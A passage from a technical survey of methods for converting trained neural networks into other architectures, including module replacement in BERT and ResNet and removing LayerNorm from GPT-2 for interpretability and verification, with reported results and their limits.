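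Other rules give the same guarantee. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Network Morphism*, set the new neuron's weights to zero on one side and to random values on the other. Painter (2024), in *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms*, adds neurons in identical pairs with outgoing weights u and −u, so their contributions cancel. Setting the weights to zero on both sides would also preserve the network's function exactly, but no gradient would reach the neuron and it would never learn. Krishnanunni, Bui-Thanh and Dawson (2025), in *Topological derivative approach for deep neural network architecture adaptation*, face the same problem when adding whole layers. They insert a layer with weights εφ, and at ε = 0 the network trains exactly as if the layer were absent. They therefore start with a nonzero ε and choose the direction φ by solving an eigenvalue problem.

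Chen and colleagues deepen a network by inserting a layer whose weight matrix is the identity. With ReLU, the deeper network computes exactly the same function as the original, because applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once. The method fails with a sigmoid, which changes the result when applied again. With batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics of the current batch, the new layer has to undo the rescaling using statistics estimated from data, so the match is only approximate.

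These rules make networks larger, which analysts rarely want, but an exact rewrite helps analysis when the larger network is of a simpler kind. For instance, a convolution is a linear map, so a fully connected layer can reproduce it with a matrix that is mostly zeros and repeats the same few weights. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) uses this to turn a convolutional network into an equivalent fully connected one, for a verifier that computes which outputs a set of inputs can produce. The conversion needs no retraining, but the matrices can be enormous. The first convolution of ResNet-18 has 9,408 weights, and for a 224 × 224 colour image the equivalent matrix has about 120 billion entries.

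### Blends, shape parameters and penalties

When no exact rewrite exists, researchers can blend the outputs of the old and new components, as Chen and Hao did to grow networks:

output = (1 − λ) · old(h) + λ · new(h)

The mixture (1 − λ) · old(h) + λ · new(h) reproduces the original component exactly at λ = 0, however bad the new component is. A step of Δλ changes the output by Δλ · (new(h) − old(h)), so the change is small if the step is small or if the two components already agree. First training the new component to imitate the old one therefore allows larger steps.

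If the rest of the network is also training, a low loss at λ = 0.99 does not guarantee that the network can do without the old component, because later layers can amplify the component's shrinking contribution. A hundredfold amplification at λ = 0.99 would restore that contribution in full, and the network would then lose it all at once at λ = 1.

A second option is to put the parameter inside the component, as Pathak and Paffenroth's activation homotopy does. Wei and colleagues use the same blend with a = 1 − λ, so that a = 1 is the linear end:

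φₐ(x) = (1 − a)φ(x) + ax

For ReLU, this gives x when x is positive and ax when it is negative, so a is the slope of the negative side. The function is exactly ReLU at a = 0 and exactly linear at a = 1, it changes smoothly as a moves between them, and the network never has to run two components. Wei and colleagues used this family to grow networks by inserting layers that were linear at first (a = 1) and learning a during training. Conversion to a linear network goes the other way and has to end at exactly a = 1, because a neuron with a = 0.98 still has a bend that a verifier must handle. Nothing in ordinary training makes a settle at exactly 1, so a schedule has to force it. Ramping the parameter of the Swish activation function works similarly. Temperature annealing, which gradually sharpens soft choices into hard ones, reaches its target only in the limit, so a jump remains when researchers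 round the choices at the end.

A growing penalty keeps the architecture fixed and pushes the weights towards the target form. Training minimises L(θ) + μP(θ), where P is zero only for networks of that form and μ rises from zero. The path starts exactly at the original network, but whether it ends exactly at the target form depends on the penalty. Suppose a single weight has loss ½(w − 1)² and the target requires w = 0. With the penalty ½μw², the minimum is at w = 1/(1 + μ), which never reaches zero, so deleting the weight always changes the network slightly. With the penalty μ|w|, the minimum is at w = 1 − μ and reaches zero at μ = 1. A drawback of the second penalty is that it also shrinks the weights that should be kept.

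### One module at a time

Researchers can also swap whole modules. The path then starts at exactly the original network, but each swap changes it abruptly, and the size of these changes can vary a lot. In *BERT-of-Theseus*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) compressed BERT, a 12-layer transformer, by training one new layer to replace each pair of old ones. They then put the new layers into the original model one at a time. On a test of whether a sentence answers a question, replacing the first pair reduced accuracy by 3.37 percentage points, and replacing any other pair reduced it by between 1.11 and 1.41. On a larger test of whether one sentence follows from another, replacing the first pair reduced accuracy by 2.65 points, and replacing each of the last two pairs reduced it by less than half a point. Xu and colleagues suggest that the early layers extract linguistic features that all the later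 layers depend on.

Replacing a smaller module changes the network less at each step, which is one attraction of removing normalization layer by layer. But each module is still replaced all at once, so the new one has to work reasonably well before it goes in, or the network has to recover afterwards.

### Setting the pace

The simplest way to pace the conversion is with a fixed schedule. *Deterministic Continuous Replacement* (Bradbury, Kasanagottu and colleagues, 2025) used one to gradually replace the attention blocks of a small image transformer with randomly initialised ones. The old blocks' share fell from 1 to 0.3 over the first 10% of training and from 0.3 to 0 over the next 10%, and the new blocks trained alone for the remaining 80%. A fixed schedule is easy to run, but it can't adjust when the loss surface flattens and the safe step shrinks.

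Xu and colleagues instead replaced modules at random. For each training batch, they swapped each module for its new version with probability p, independently of the others, and kept the old modules' weights frozen. The probability started at 0.1 or 0.3 and rose linearly to 1. With six modules and p = 0.1, only about 53% of batches (0.9⁶) initially run the original network unchanged.

Each batch sees modules that are wholly old or wholly new, yet the average loss still changes smoothly. If L_S is the loss with the set S of modules replaced, out of n, the average over the coin flips is

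L(θ, p) = Σ_S p^|S| (1 − p)^(n−|S|) L_S(θ)

This is a polynomial in p that equals the original model's loss at p = 0 and the fully converted model's loss at p = 1. Random replacement is therefore a continuation method with λ = p and a good deal of added noise.

The compressed BERT ran 1.94 times as fast as the original and scored 81.2 on the development set of GLUE, a collection of language tests, which is 98.4% of the original's 82.5. On the test set, it kept 98.3% of the original's score. Keeping BERT's first six layers and fine-tuning them gave 77.2 on the development set, and ordinary distillation gave 78.5. The new modules also started as copies of those six layers, so the four-point gain over fine-tuning is the fairer measure of what replacement added.

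The direction of the schedule also mattered. On a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the model scored 51.1 with a rising probability, 44.4 with a constant one and 42.8 with a falling one. The rising schedule gave the highest score on every GLUE task, though sometimes only by a few tenths of a point. Part of this advantage could come from the learning rate. A new module learns only when it is in use, so a rising p also gradually raises the module's average learning rate, and Xu and colleagues note that such a warm-up helps transformers train.

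Bradbury and colleagues calculate the noise that the coin flips add to the gradient. If g is the gradient that a new module would receive on some batch, multiplying it by a coin that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise adds a variance of p(1 − p)‖g‖², which is largest at p = ½. A blend has no coin flips, so it avoids this variance. In their experiment, the blend reached a given accuracy sooner than random replacement did, but the final accuracies were similar, at about 78–80%. This suggests that the noise slows training more than it lowers final accuracy. However, they ran only one random seed and replaced attention with attention, so the result concerns the stability of the swap and provides little evidence about changing to a different kind of module.

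The third approach is to wait for the network to recover before moving on. Krishnanunni and colleagues added each layer based on either a preset schedule or a validation score. Subramaniam and colleagues, who replaced ResNet-18's convolutions one layer at a time, first set the length of every stage by hand and then tried an automatic rule. The rule ended a stage once the mismatch with the original fell below 0.01, or after 100 epochs, and lowered the learning rate whenever progress stalled. It scored about one percentage point lower than the hand-set schedule on two image conversions (60.96% instead of 62.12% on ResNet-18) and slightly better on a language model.

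Waiting seems the most sensible of the three when the difficulty varies along the path, and some methods for making weights sparse use a similar control, holding the loss below a limit. But a rule based only on the task loss could count a fall through a fold as a recovery, and measuring the mismatch with the original network gives better protection against this error.

### How Network of Theseus works

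Subramaniam and colleagues' method, Network of Theseus, is the broadest test so far of converting one module at a time. The layers not yet replaced stay frozen while the replacements train to match the original's activations. If I is the set of layers being trained, the loss is

L_I = (1/|I|) Σ_{i∈I} [1 − CKA(Aᵢ, Bᵢ)]

where Aᵢ holds the original's activations at layer i and Bᵢ the new network's. Once every layer is new, the whole network trains on the task for 100 epochs.

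*CKA* (centred kernel alignment) measures whether two layers treat the same inputs as alike. Run b inputs through both networks and stack the activations as rows, so that A has b rows and as many columns as the layer has neurons. Scale each row to length one. The b × b matrix K = AAᵀ then holds the similarity of every pair of inputs in the first network, and M = BBᵀ does the same for the second. After centring both matrices (subtracting row and column means) to get K̃ and M̃,

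CKA(A, B) = tr(K̃M̃) / √(tr(K̃K̃) · tr(M̃M̃))

The result is 1 when the two patterns of similarity are the same up to scale, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. K and M are the same size regardless of the layers' widths, so CKA can compare a convolution with a recurrent layer.

Because of this flexibility, a new layer can get a perfect CKA score and still be unable to replace the old one. If the new layer outputs a rotated copy of the old activations, B = AQ with Q a rotation, then BBᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ and CKA is 1. But the next layer was trained on A and may not work properly with AQ as its input.

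Subramaniam and colleagues compared four schedules:

- *Progressive*: add one layer per stage and keep training all the earlier replacements along with it.
- *Joint*: replace every layer at once and match them all together.
- *Independent*: train each new layer separately on the original's activations, then assemble them.
- *Sequential*: add one layer per stage, but freeze each replacement once its stage is over.

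The baseline, naive replacement, trains all the new layers at once on the task alone. The image rows below give accuracy on ImageNet, and the GPT-2 rows give perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia text.

| Conversion | Original | Naive | Progressive | Joint | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to MLP | 69.66% | 40.01% | 62.12% | 57.98% | 45.10% | 30.73% |
| DINOv2 to MLP | 81.03% | 68.72% | 72.56% | 70.42% | 66.02% | 47.15% |
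| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 76.13% | 68.90% | 73.81% | 70.38% | 61.51% | 61.08% |
| GPT-2 to recurrent network | 37.50 | 119.44 | 50.58 | 57.69 | 100.94 | 121.36 |
| GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Small | 22.05 | 28.01 | 24.98 | 25.04 | 33.66 | 29.62 |

DINOv2 is an image transformer, and its conversion replaces attention with MLPs that process each image patch separately. The GPT-2 conversion in the fourth row replaces each attention layer with two simple recurrent layers, which process the text in order and pass a memory vector from each step to the next.

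Sequential replacement does worse than naive replacement in all five rows. Each new layer has to work from the output of the frozen layers before it, and errors in those layers can't be corrected while they are frozen. If each of 20 layers kept 97% of what the next one needs, only about 54% would be left at the end (0.97²⁰). The final training on the task unfreezes every layer, but it evidently can't make up for such a poor start.

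Independent training avoids this build-up because every layer learns from the original network's clean activations. Once the new layers are assembled, however, each receives the output of another new layer instead, and Subramaniam and colleagues attribute the resulting trouble to this shift in inputs. The rotation problem makes it worse, since even layers that each score a perfect CKA may not work together.

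Joint replacement has neither fault, and it comes second in every row. Its later layers have to learn while the earlier ones are still changing rapidly. Progressive replacement lets the early layers settle before it adds the later ones, and still lets the early layers adjust afterwards. Subramaniam and colleagues think joint replacement may just need longer training, which could shrink its disadvantage. For the two GPT-2 models of different sizes, the gap between the two methods is already within the spread between runs.

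Progressive replacement requires a lot of training. The listed stages for the ResNet-18 conversion add up to 1,105 epochs of matching, eleven times as long as the task training that followed. The layers where ResNet-18 shrinks the image were among the hardest to match, and later layers were generally harder than early ones.

The conversion from ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 trains each new block to match the output of several old ones. The old and new blocks never run together in a hybrid network, so this is also not a path in the usual sense. It is closer to distillation in stages than to changing a working model.

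### What the original contributes

Much of the gain in these results may come from giving the target network a better starting point for ordinary training. The results may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem that a network's learned function can move between architectures.

An experiment in which Subramaniam and colleagues started from a bad model supports this. They converted an MLP with 32.18% accuracy into a ResNet-18 with 67.54% accuracy, close to the 68.90% that a ResNet-18 reached without any matching. A procedure that preserved the original's function should have produced a network with about 32% accuracy, so the final training on the task must have supplied most of the result.

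Results with untrained originals support the same conclusion. The untrained ResNet-18 led to a result of 60.85%, which achieves 94% of the improvement over naive replacement that the trained one gave. For GPT-2 and the recurrent network, the untrained original led to a perplexity of 58.26, which achieves about 84% of the improvement when measured in loss.

An untrained network has only its architecture to pass on. A convolution with random filters still treats every part of an image alike and combines only neighbouring pixels, so its activations group images usefully. Distillation on outputs does not transfer this. When Subramaniam and colleagues used the outputs of an untrained ResNet-18 as training targets at each stage, the MLP reached only 31.11%, worse than naive replacement.

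In an earlier paper from the same group, *Training the Untrainable*, Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024) trained a 50-layer fully connected network on images while matching its activations to a ResNet's. Without the matching, the network overfitted immediately. Matching for only the first 150 steps was enough to prevent this, so they concluded that a better initialisation for such networks probably exists. An untrained ResNet was a better guide than a trained one. It raised the network's top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among its five best guesses) from 1.65% to 13.10%, compared with 7.50% for the trained ResNet.

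The gradual schedule may not always be necessary either. Subramaniam and colleagues also tried converting GPT-2 with a learned linear map that translates between the two networks' activations. Perplexity was 45.18 with a trained original and 44.45 with an untrained one, both better than the 50.58 from progressive replacement.

Some of the evidence does suggest that what the original had learned matters. With DINOv2, naive replacement gave 68.72%, an untrained original 70.39% and a trained one 72.56%, so more than half of the gain over naive replacement depended on training. Under a second similarity measure, based on which inputs are nearest neighbours, the untrained DINOv2 didn't help (68.15%). In the earlier paper, Subramaniam and colleagues also guided two identical fully connected networks with different models, a ResNet and an image transformer. The two guided networks then agreed in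 their errors about as much as the two guides did. The guides therefore affected the networks differently, but comparing the guided networks with each other doesn't establish that either one makes the same mistakes as its own guide.

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, rewrote a small convolutional network as an exactly equivalent fully connected one at various points in its training, then continued training without the convolutional constraints. On CIFAR-10, starting from the untrained convolutional network gave 62.5% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for a standard fully connected network, so here too the architecture alone provided a better start. But the fully trained convolutional network had about 72%, and its rewritten version kept that accuracy. The untrained start therefore accounts for only about a third of the advantage,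 whereas it accounts for nearly all of it in the ResNet-18 conversion.

d'Ascoli and colleagues also measured how far the rewritten networks moved. The weights that a convolution would have fixed at zero never grew beyond 8% of the total (by norm), compared with about 97% in a standard fully connected network. A conversion that starts exactly at the original and stays this close to it has a much better claim to have kept what the original learned than one that matches similarity patterns and then trains on the task for 100 epochs.

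## Removing layer normalization from trained transformers

Removing LayerNorm changes a language model much less than replacing its layers with another kind. The conversion keeps every weight matrix and removes only the division by a standard deviation. Researchers have documented it in unusual detail for GPT-2, including the ways it can fail.

### Why the division matters

For a vector x with d entries, LayerNorm computes

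LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, where σ = √((1/d) Σ(xᵢ − μ)² + ε)

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries, γ and β are the learned constants, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Neighbouring weight matrices can absorb the mean subtraction, γ and β exactly, but not the division, because σ is different for every token. RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the mean subtraction but still divides by a number that is different for every token.

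A residual stream with three entries is enough to show the effect (ignoring γ, β and ε). Suppose attention head A writes (2, −1, −1) to the stream. The mean is 0 and σ is √2 ≈ 1.41, so the normalized vector is (1.41, −0.71, −0.71). If head B then adds (0, 3, −3), the stream becomes (2, 2, −4). The mean is still 0, but σ doubles to 2.83 and the normalized vector becomes (0.71, 0.71, −1.41). B added nothing to the first entry, yet it halved that entry's normalized value. In a real transformer, every earlier component contributes to σ in this way.

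Researchers usually work around this by freezing the scale σ. They record it while the intact model runs, then reuse it when they delete or change a component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this in GPT-2 Small while looking for backup heads, which become more active when researchers delete the heads that normally do a job. Freezing σ raised a score for telling known backups from other heads from 0.941 to 0.983 (1 is perfect), so changes in scale had been making the backups harder to distinguish. But the real network recomputes σ after every change, so freezing σ means studying a different network.

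### One LayerNorm at a time

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to work with a permanently frozen LayerNorm scale. The replacement keeps LayerNorm's formula but substitutes a constant σ̄, the average of σ over many tokens, for σ. This makes it a linear map plus a constant, so the next weight matrix can absorb it.

GPT-2 Small has 25 LayerNorms. When Heimersheim froze all of them at once, the loss either became NaN or stayed far above 20, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give 10.8. This probably happens because σ varies little across ordinary tokens but is much larger at the first position and at end-of-text markers. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector is close to ten times as long as the others. LayerNorm removes this difference by dividing each vector by its own σ. If every vector is divided by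 the same average σ instead, later components receive an input several times too large at the first position. Their outputs then change σ for the next layer, so its constant is wrong too, and no LayerNorm is left to reset the scale.

However, in one run Heimersheim froze all 24 LayerNorms inside the layers in a single step, but kept the final one for longer and gave the unusual tokens a separate constant. That model recovered to a loss of 3.13, compared with 2.99 for a model that had kept its LayerNorms through similar fine-tuning. This loss is poor but far from a collapse, so keeping the final LayerNorm for longer or using the separate constant probably helped a lot to prevent one.

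The full procedure, as Baroni and colleagues later refined it, is:

1. Fine-tune for 20 to 50 steps with every LayerNorm in place. Each step uses about half a million tokens of OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data.
2. Freeze the LayerNorms that feed the MLPs, one layer at a time from the bottom up, with two to four training steps after each.
3. Do the same for the LayerNorms that feed the queries and keys.
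4. Do the same for the values, with gaps of three to six steps.
5. Freeze the final LayerNorm, just before the matrix that produces the logits, and train a little longer.

GPT-2 normally uses one LayerNorm for queries, keys and values. Heimersheim split it into one for queries and keys and another for values, because the value side was more sensitive to freezing. With the split, GPT-2 XL needs 145 separate removals, which Baroni and colleagues made between steps 50 and 722.

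They also made two changes to cope with larger models. The average σ drifts during fine-tuning, so they recompute it as they go and freeze it only at the moment of removal. They also add an *auxiliary loss*, a second training target that evens out σ across positions:

L_aux = λ · average of (σₛ − σ̂)²

Here λ is a small weight, σₛ is the standard deviation at position s in the final LayerNorm, and σ̂ is its average over ordinary tokens. The penalty is largest for the first token, and as that token's σ falls, a single constant begins to work for every position. An early version without this loss worked on GPT-2 Small but failed on the larger models.

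LayerNorms don't always have to be removed one at a time. In some runs, Baroni and colleagues could remove the MLP LayerNorms, or the query and key ones, from all layers simultaneously, and only the value LayerNorms always needed gaps between removals. Heimersheim had already found some evidence for this, as one schedule froze all twelve MLP LayerNorms in one step and still finished within 0.014 nats of the best schedule.

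The values may be more delicate because a value vector that is too large at the first position affects every later position that attends to it, and many of GPT-2's heads attend heavily to the first token. By contrast, an MLP's error initially affects only its own position, and softmax keeps attention weights between zero and one however wrong the scores are.

### What it cost

Baroni and colleagues compared each converted model with a control that was fine-tuned for the same amount but kept its LayerNorms. The table gives losses in nats. The Pile is a large collection of mixed text. Its filtered version leaves out sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

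| GPT-2 model | Steps | OpenWebText, control | OpenWebText, converted | Filtered Pile, original | Filtered Pile, control | Filtered Pile, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

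On OpenWebText, the converted models are 0.014 to 0.067 nats worse than the controls. On the filtered Pile, the converted Large model is 0.081 nats worse than the original, but the control is also 0.073 nats worse, so most of the difference comes from fine-tuning on narrower text.

The gap to the control stayed roughly constant with longer training, so Baroni and colleagues think LayerNorm gives a small benefit that fine-tuning can't replace. Heimersheim estimated that, for the same computing budget, a 0.05-nat increase in loss is like having a model of 93 million parameters instead of 117 million. That difference is modest for a research model, though it would be noticeable in a product.

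The conversion needed 0.3% to 1% of the original amount of training data. For GPT-2 XL it took 26 hours on one GPU, compared with 14 for the control.

### What analysts gained

Removing layer normalization most clearly improves *direct logit attribution*, which estimates each component's direct contribution to a token's logit. This method divides the component's output by the σ recorded on the intact run, then multiplies the result by the final matrix. In the three-entry example, suppose a token's logit equals the first entry of the normalized vector. With both heads active, the logit is 0.71, and direct logit attribution assigns 2/2.83 = 0.71 to A and 0 to B. But without B the logit would be 1.41, so B's true direct effect is −0.71.

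Baroni and colleagues measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. On average, the estimate missed the true direct effect by 49% of the typical effect's size, and by 58% in the control. In the converted model the error was exactly zero, because a constant σ̄ makes the two calculations algebraically identical. The 49% error suggests that researchers who use this method on ordinary models are often badly wrong about individual heads.

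*Attribution patching* did not improve. It is a shortcut for activation patching, in which researchers copy one activation from a run on a "clean" prompt into a run on a "corrupted" one and see how the answer changes. Activation patching needs a new run for every activation tested. Attribution patching instead estimates every change from a single gradient:

change ≈ ∇f · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing one activation with another by treating the model as linear between them, so any curvature causes errors. Interpretability researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused many of these errors. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people receives something. Removing LayerNorm made the estimates slightly worse on average, but the change (−0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across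 layers) was effectively zero. Softmax and the MLPs' activation functions must therefore account for most of the error.

### What changed inside

In the converted models, the first token's vector is no longer unusually long. One early layer of ordinary GPT-2 Medium increases its length from about 500 to 3,600, whereas in the converted model it stays between about 300 and 500. The auxiliary loss encourages this change, but it also appeared in runs without that loss.

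Ordinary transformers also have *attention sinks*, heads that put much of their attention on the first token whatever the text. Baroni and colleagues count a head as a sink if the first token gets at least 30% of its attention. In GPT-2 Medium, 55% of heads were sinks before conversion and 45% afterwards. The first token's very long vector was a leading explanation for sinks, so it is surprising that most remained without it.

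The conversion also disabled the *confidence neurons* in the last MLP, which control the model's confidence through the final LayerNorm. These neurons add long vectors in directions that the final matrix maps almost to zero. The vectors favour no token, but they raise σ, so the final LayerNorm shrinks all the logits together.

Head B in the example works the same way. Suppose two candidate tokens have logits equal to plus and minus the first normalized entry. With A alone, their logits differ by 2.83 and the favoured token gets 94% of the probability. When B doubles σ, the difference falls to 1.41 and the probability to 80%. If σ were replaced with a constant σ̄, B would not affect the difference or the probability.

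Baroni and colleagues tested this by fixing the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average values. In the original model, this reduced the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how spread out they are) by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the converted model, neither changed. The neurons' weights still have the pattern that identifies them as confidence neurons, so someone who inspected only the weights would wrongly conclude that they still worked.

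### Overconfidence

The converted models are also overconfident. GPT-2 Medium's average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (Baroni and colleagues print 0.0019 instead of 0.019, but this must be a typo, since their confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020.) The calibration error rose much less in GPT-2 XL, from 0.022 to 0.025.

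Losing the confidence neurons explains only part of this. Disabling the top three in the GPT-2 Small control lowered its entropy to the converted model's level, but a loss gap of about 0.06 nats remained.

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, offer a further explanation. With a final LayerNorm, stretching the last hidden vector h has no effect, because the division cancels it. Without one, the logits z stretch along with h. If the stretch factor is α, the loss at α = 1 changes at the rate

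d(loss)/dα = Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ − z_y

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and y is the correct token. Whenever the correct token already has the highest logit, this is negative, so training can lower the loss just by making h longer and the model more confident. On tokens that the model gets wrong the push can reverse, so the formula doesn't prove that a model will end up overconfident overall. In the small models that Kanavalau and colleagues trained without a final normalization layer, however, the logits did grow rapidly. The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues doesn't prevent this, because it only makes σ equal across positions, and σ can grow at all of them together.

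### Three sequences that broke GPT-2 XL

On the unfiltered Pile, the converted GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original. Baroni and colleagues traced the high mean to three sequences out of 10,000. The median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, and the range covering 99.9% of losses was also similar, reaching 48.6 instead of 43.0.

All three sequences contained tokens or combinations of tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as a line break followed by a tab. In one sequence, a piece of computer code, the loss first jumped to 51 at a tab character, then later reached about 600,000 and did not recover. The highest losses across the three sequences were around 5 million.

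Losses like these are impossible in the original model. Before scaling by γ and shifting by β, LayerNorm's output vector has length at most √d, which is 40 in GPT-2 XL, so the logits are bounded for every input. Removing the final LayerNorm removes this bound. Fine-tuning can teach the model to keep its vectors at a reasonable size on the training text, but doesn't guarantee that it will do so on other text.

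The Large model has a milder version of the problem. Its gap to the control is under 0.01 nats on the filtered Pile but 0.13 on the unfiltered Pile. Testing only on ordinary validation text would have missed both failures.

Gradients also sometimes exploded during training, either over several steps or in a single one, most often while the value LayerNorms were being frozen. In a blog post about the work, Baroni and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the frozen σ̄ and the actual σ. They still call the procedure unstable, although larger batches, more careful averaging and restarts from saved checkpoints helped.

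### Turning every LayerNorm down together

Kanavalau and colleagues replaced the many small jumps with a true continuation. Each LayerNorm becomes a blend:

output = β + g · γ ⊙ (h − μ)/σ + (1 − g) · c · γ̃ ⊙ (h − μ)

The whole network shares a single gate g, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 and so corresponds to 1 − λ. The vector γ̃ starts as a copy of γ and then trains separately. The constant c is the value that gives the best least-squares match to the original LayerNorm's output when g starts to fall. Heimersheim had suggested a similar blend in 2024 but explored it only briefly.

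They also changed the auxiliary loss to pull σ before the final LayerNorm towards a fixed number recorded at the start. This stops the whole model from drifting to larger scales.

For GPT-2 XL, the gate closed between steps 50 and 700, fading out all the LayerNorms together, and the model still worked. The sudden change therefore breaks GPT-2, not the removal of all the LayerNorms at the same time. On OpenWebText, the results were better than those of Baroni and colleagues for Small and Large and worse for Medium and XL, but never by more than 0.025 nats.

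The two methods differ most on the unfiltered Pile. The gated XL model had a loss of 2.65, compared with 130.2 for the model with sequential removals and 2.47 for the control. The fixed scale target is a plausible reason, but the gate and the target changed together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Three rare sequences caused the earlier failure, and one good average loss can't rule out other sequences like them.

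Kanavalau and colleagues prefer to keep the final LayerNorm, because that version was the most stable in their experiments. This is an awkward compromise for interpretability, since the final LayerNorm is the one that makes direct logit attribution inexact. The Large model also had a higher loss on the unfiltered Pile when they kept the final LayerNorm (2.79) than when they removed every LayerNorm (2.65).

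### Beyond GPT-2

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, extended the removal to a GPT-2-sized model with sparser attention and a simpler activation function. Freezing all 25 LayerNorms one after another during 5,000 training steps raised the OpenWebText loss by only 0.0087 nats. This figure somewhat understates the effect of freezing, because the baseline was the model before those extra steps rather than a control that was also trained for them.

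Somani also shows what a verifier gains. Without a final LayerNorm, each logit is a linear function of the last hidden vector, u_t · r + b_t for token t. Suppose the correct token y leads rival t by a margin m_t, and every entry of r can move by up to ε. The lead can then shrink by at most ε‖u_y − u_t‖₁, where the last factor is the sum of the absolute differences between the two tokens' weights. The decision is safe exactly when ε is below

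minimum over t of m_t / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁

In a tiny model that used a piecewise-linear normalization layer in place of layer normalization, the verifier couldn't determine robustness for half of the inputs, although none of them was an actual failure. After the model was retrained without normalization, the verifier proved all of them robust at the same perturbation sizes. The proof covers only changes to the last hidden vector, a much weaker guarantee than one covering changes to the input text.

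Evidence from newer and larger language models is still missing. Kanavalau and colleagues removed RMSNorm while training models from scratch, but only in models of up to 30 million parameters. Baroni and colleagues started work on Pythia, another family of open models, but ran out of time to finish before publishing their first results. Their original paper concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". Baroni, Khara and colleagues narrowed both the title and the claim for the 2026 conference version. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* concludes only that LayerNorm isn't essential in the models tested. Their slides list as open questions whether removal generalises beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia, why the converted models are overconfident, and what makes the removal unstable.

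### Dynamic Tanh as a partial alternative

It is also possible to replace LayerNorm with something simpler that isn't linear. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) proposes *Dynamic Tanh*, which computes

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and α is a learned constant. Each output entry depends only on the matching input entry. In the earlier example, with α = 0.5 and γ and β left out, the first entry becomes tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 whether or not head B is active. The outputs are also bounded, so a final Dynamic Tanh layer limits how large the logits can get, while a linear replacement does not.

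*SCALAR* (2025) used Dynamic Tanh in toy language models because it acts on each entry separately, which made it practical to compute the Jacobian of a whole MLP block. The Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output changes with each input.

But the effects of separate contributions to the same entry still don't sum. If another head added 2 to the first entry, the output would rise from 0.76 to tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 instead of doubling, so direct logit attribution would remain inexact. Dynamic Tanh removes the interaction between entries but still applies a nonlinear function to each one, which is the same obstacle that activation functions present.

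## Replacing activation functions with linear or bilinear ones

A transformer without normalization still has an activation function in every MLP, so analysts can't work out what the layer does from its weights alone. Suppose one feature adds 1 to a ReLU neuron's input and another subtracts 2. The neuron outputs 1 when only the first feature is present and 0 when both are, so the first feature's effect depends on the second. A real neuron can receive thousands of features, and its weights don't show which of them will occur together.

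The activation function also ties the analysis to individual neurons. Analysts can rewrite a linear map in whichever basis is easiest to interpret, but φ acts on each neuron's value separately, so rotating the vector before φ gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. Researchers therefore usually study how the neurons respond to a large body of text, and their conclusions may not hold for other text.

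### Exact linear maps of an unchanged network

In a ReLU network, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, so an analyst can get an exact linear map for that input without converting the network. Setting the outgoing weights of the off neurons to zero and multiplying the matrices gives this map, which is exact for every input with the same on/off pattern. *The Self-Simplifying Machine* (Knauth, 2020) gives the map and the inequalities that mark where it applies. However, the number of patterns can double with each added neuron.

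Knauth "flattens" the network. The method collects the linear maps that a deep classifier applies to real data, turns each into a neuron of a new network with one hidden layer, and fits only the output weights. In preliminary tests, the flattened networks were about as accurate as the deep ones, but they only approximate the originals.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extends exact maps to language models with up to 70 billion parameters. In many of these models, each MLP neuron multiplies one linear function of the layer's input by a second linear function passed through the activation SiLU(x) = x · sigmoid(x). Golden holds the whole SiLU output, the attention weights and the normalization scale at their values for the current input. The rest of the model is then linear, with one matrix for each input token, and it reproduces the final vector with a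 relative error of about 10⁻⁶.

The map holds only at the input where Golden computed it. Suppose both linear functions in a neuron equal x, so that it computes x · SiLU(x). At x = 2, the frozen factor SiLU(2) is 1.76, which gives the correct output of 3.52. At x = −2, the same factor gives −3.52, but the correct output is 0.48. Matching the output at one input is also weak evidence that the map's matrix is meaningful, because infinitely many matrices turn any given nonzero vector into any other. Better evidence is that a few directions dominate each matrix, and many of those directions correspond to words related to the likely next token. Each matrix still describes only one prediction. Changing the architecture could give a description that covers every input.

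### Making whole layers linear

The simplest change is to replace an MLP with a linear map. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, fitted a linear map from each MLP's inputs to its outputs on 10,000 tokens, then swapped it in without retraining. The table gives the increase in perplexity from replacing a single layer.

| Model | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
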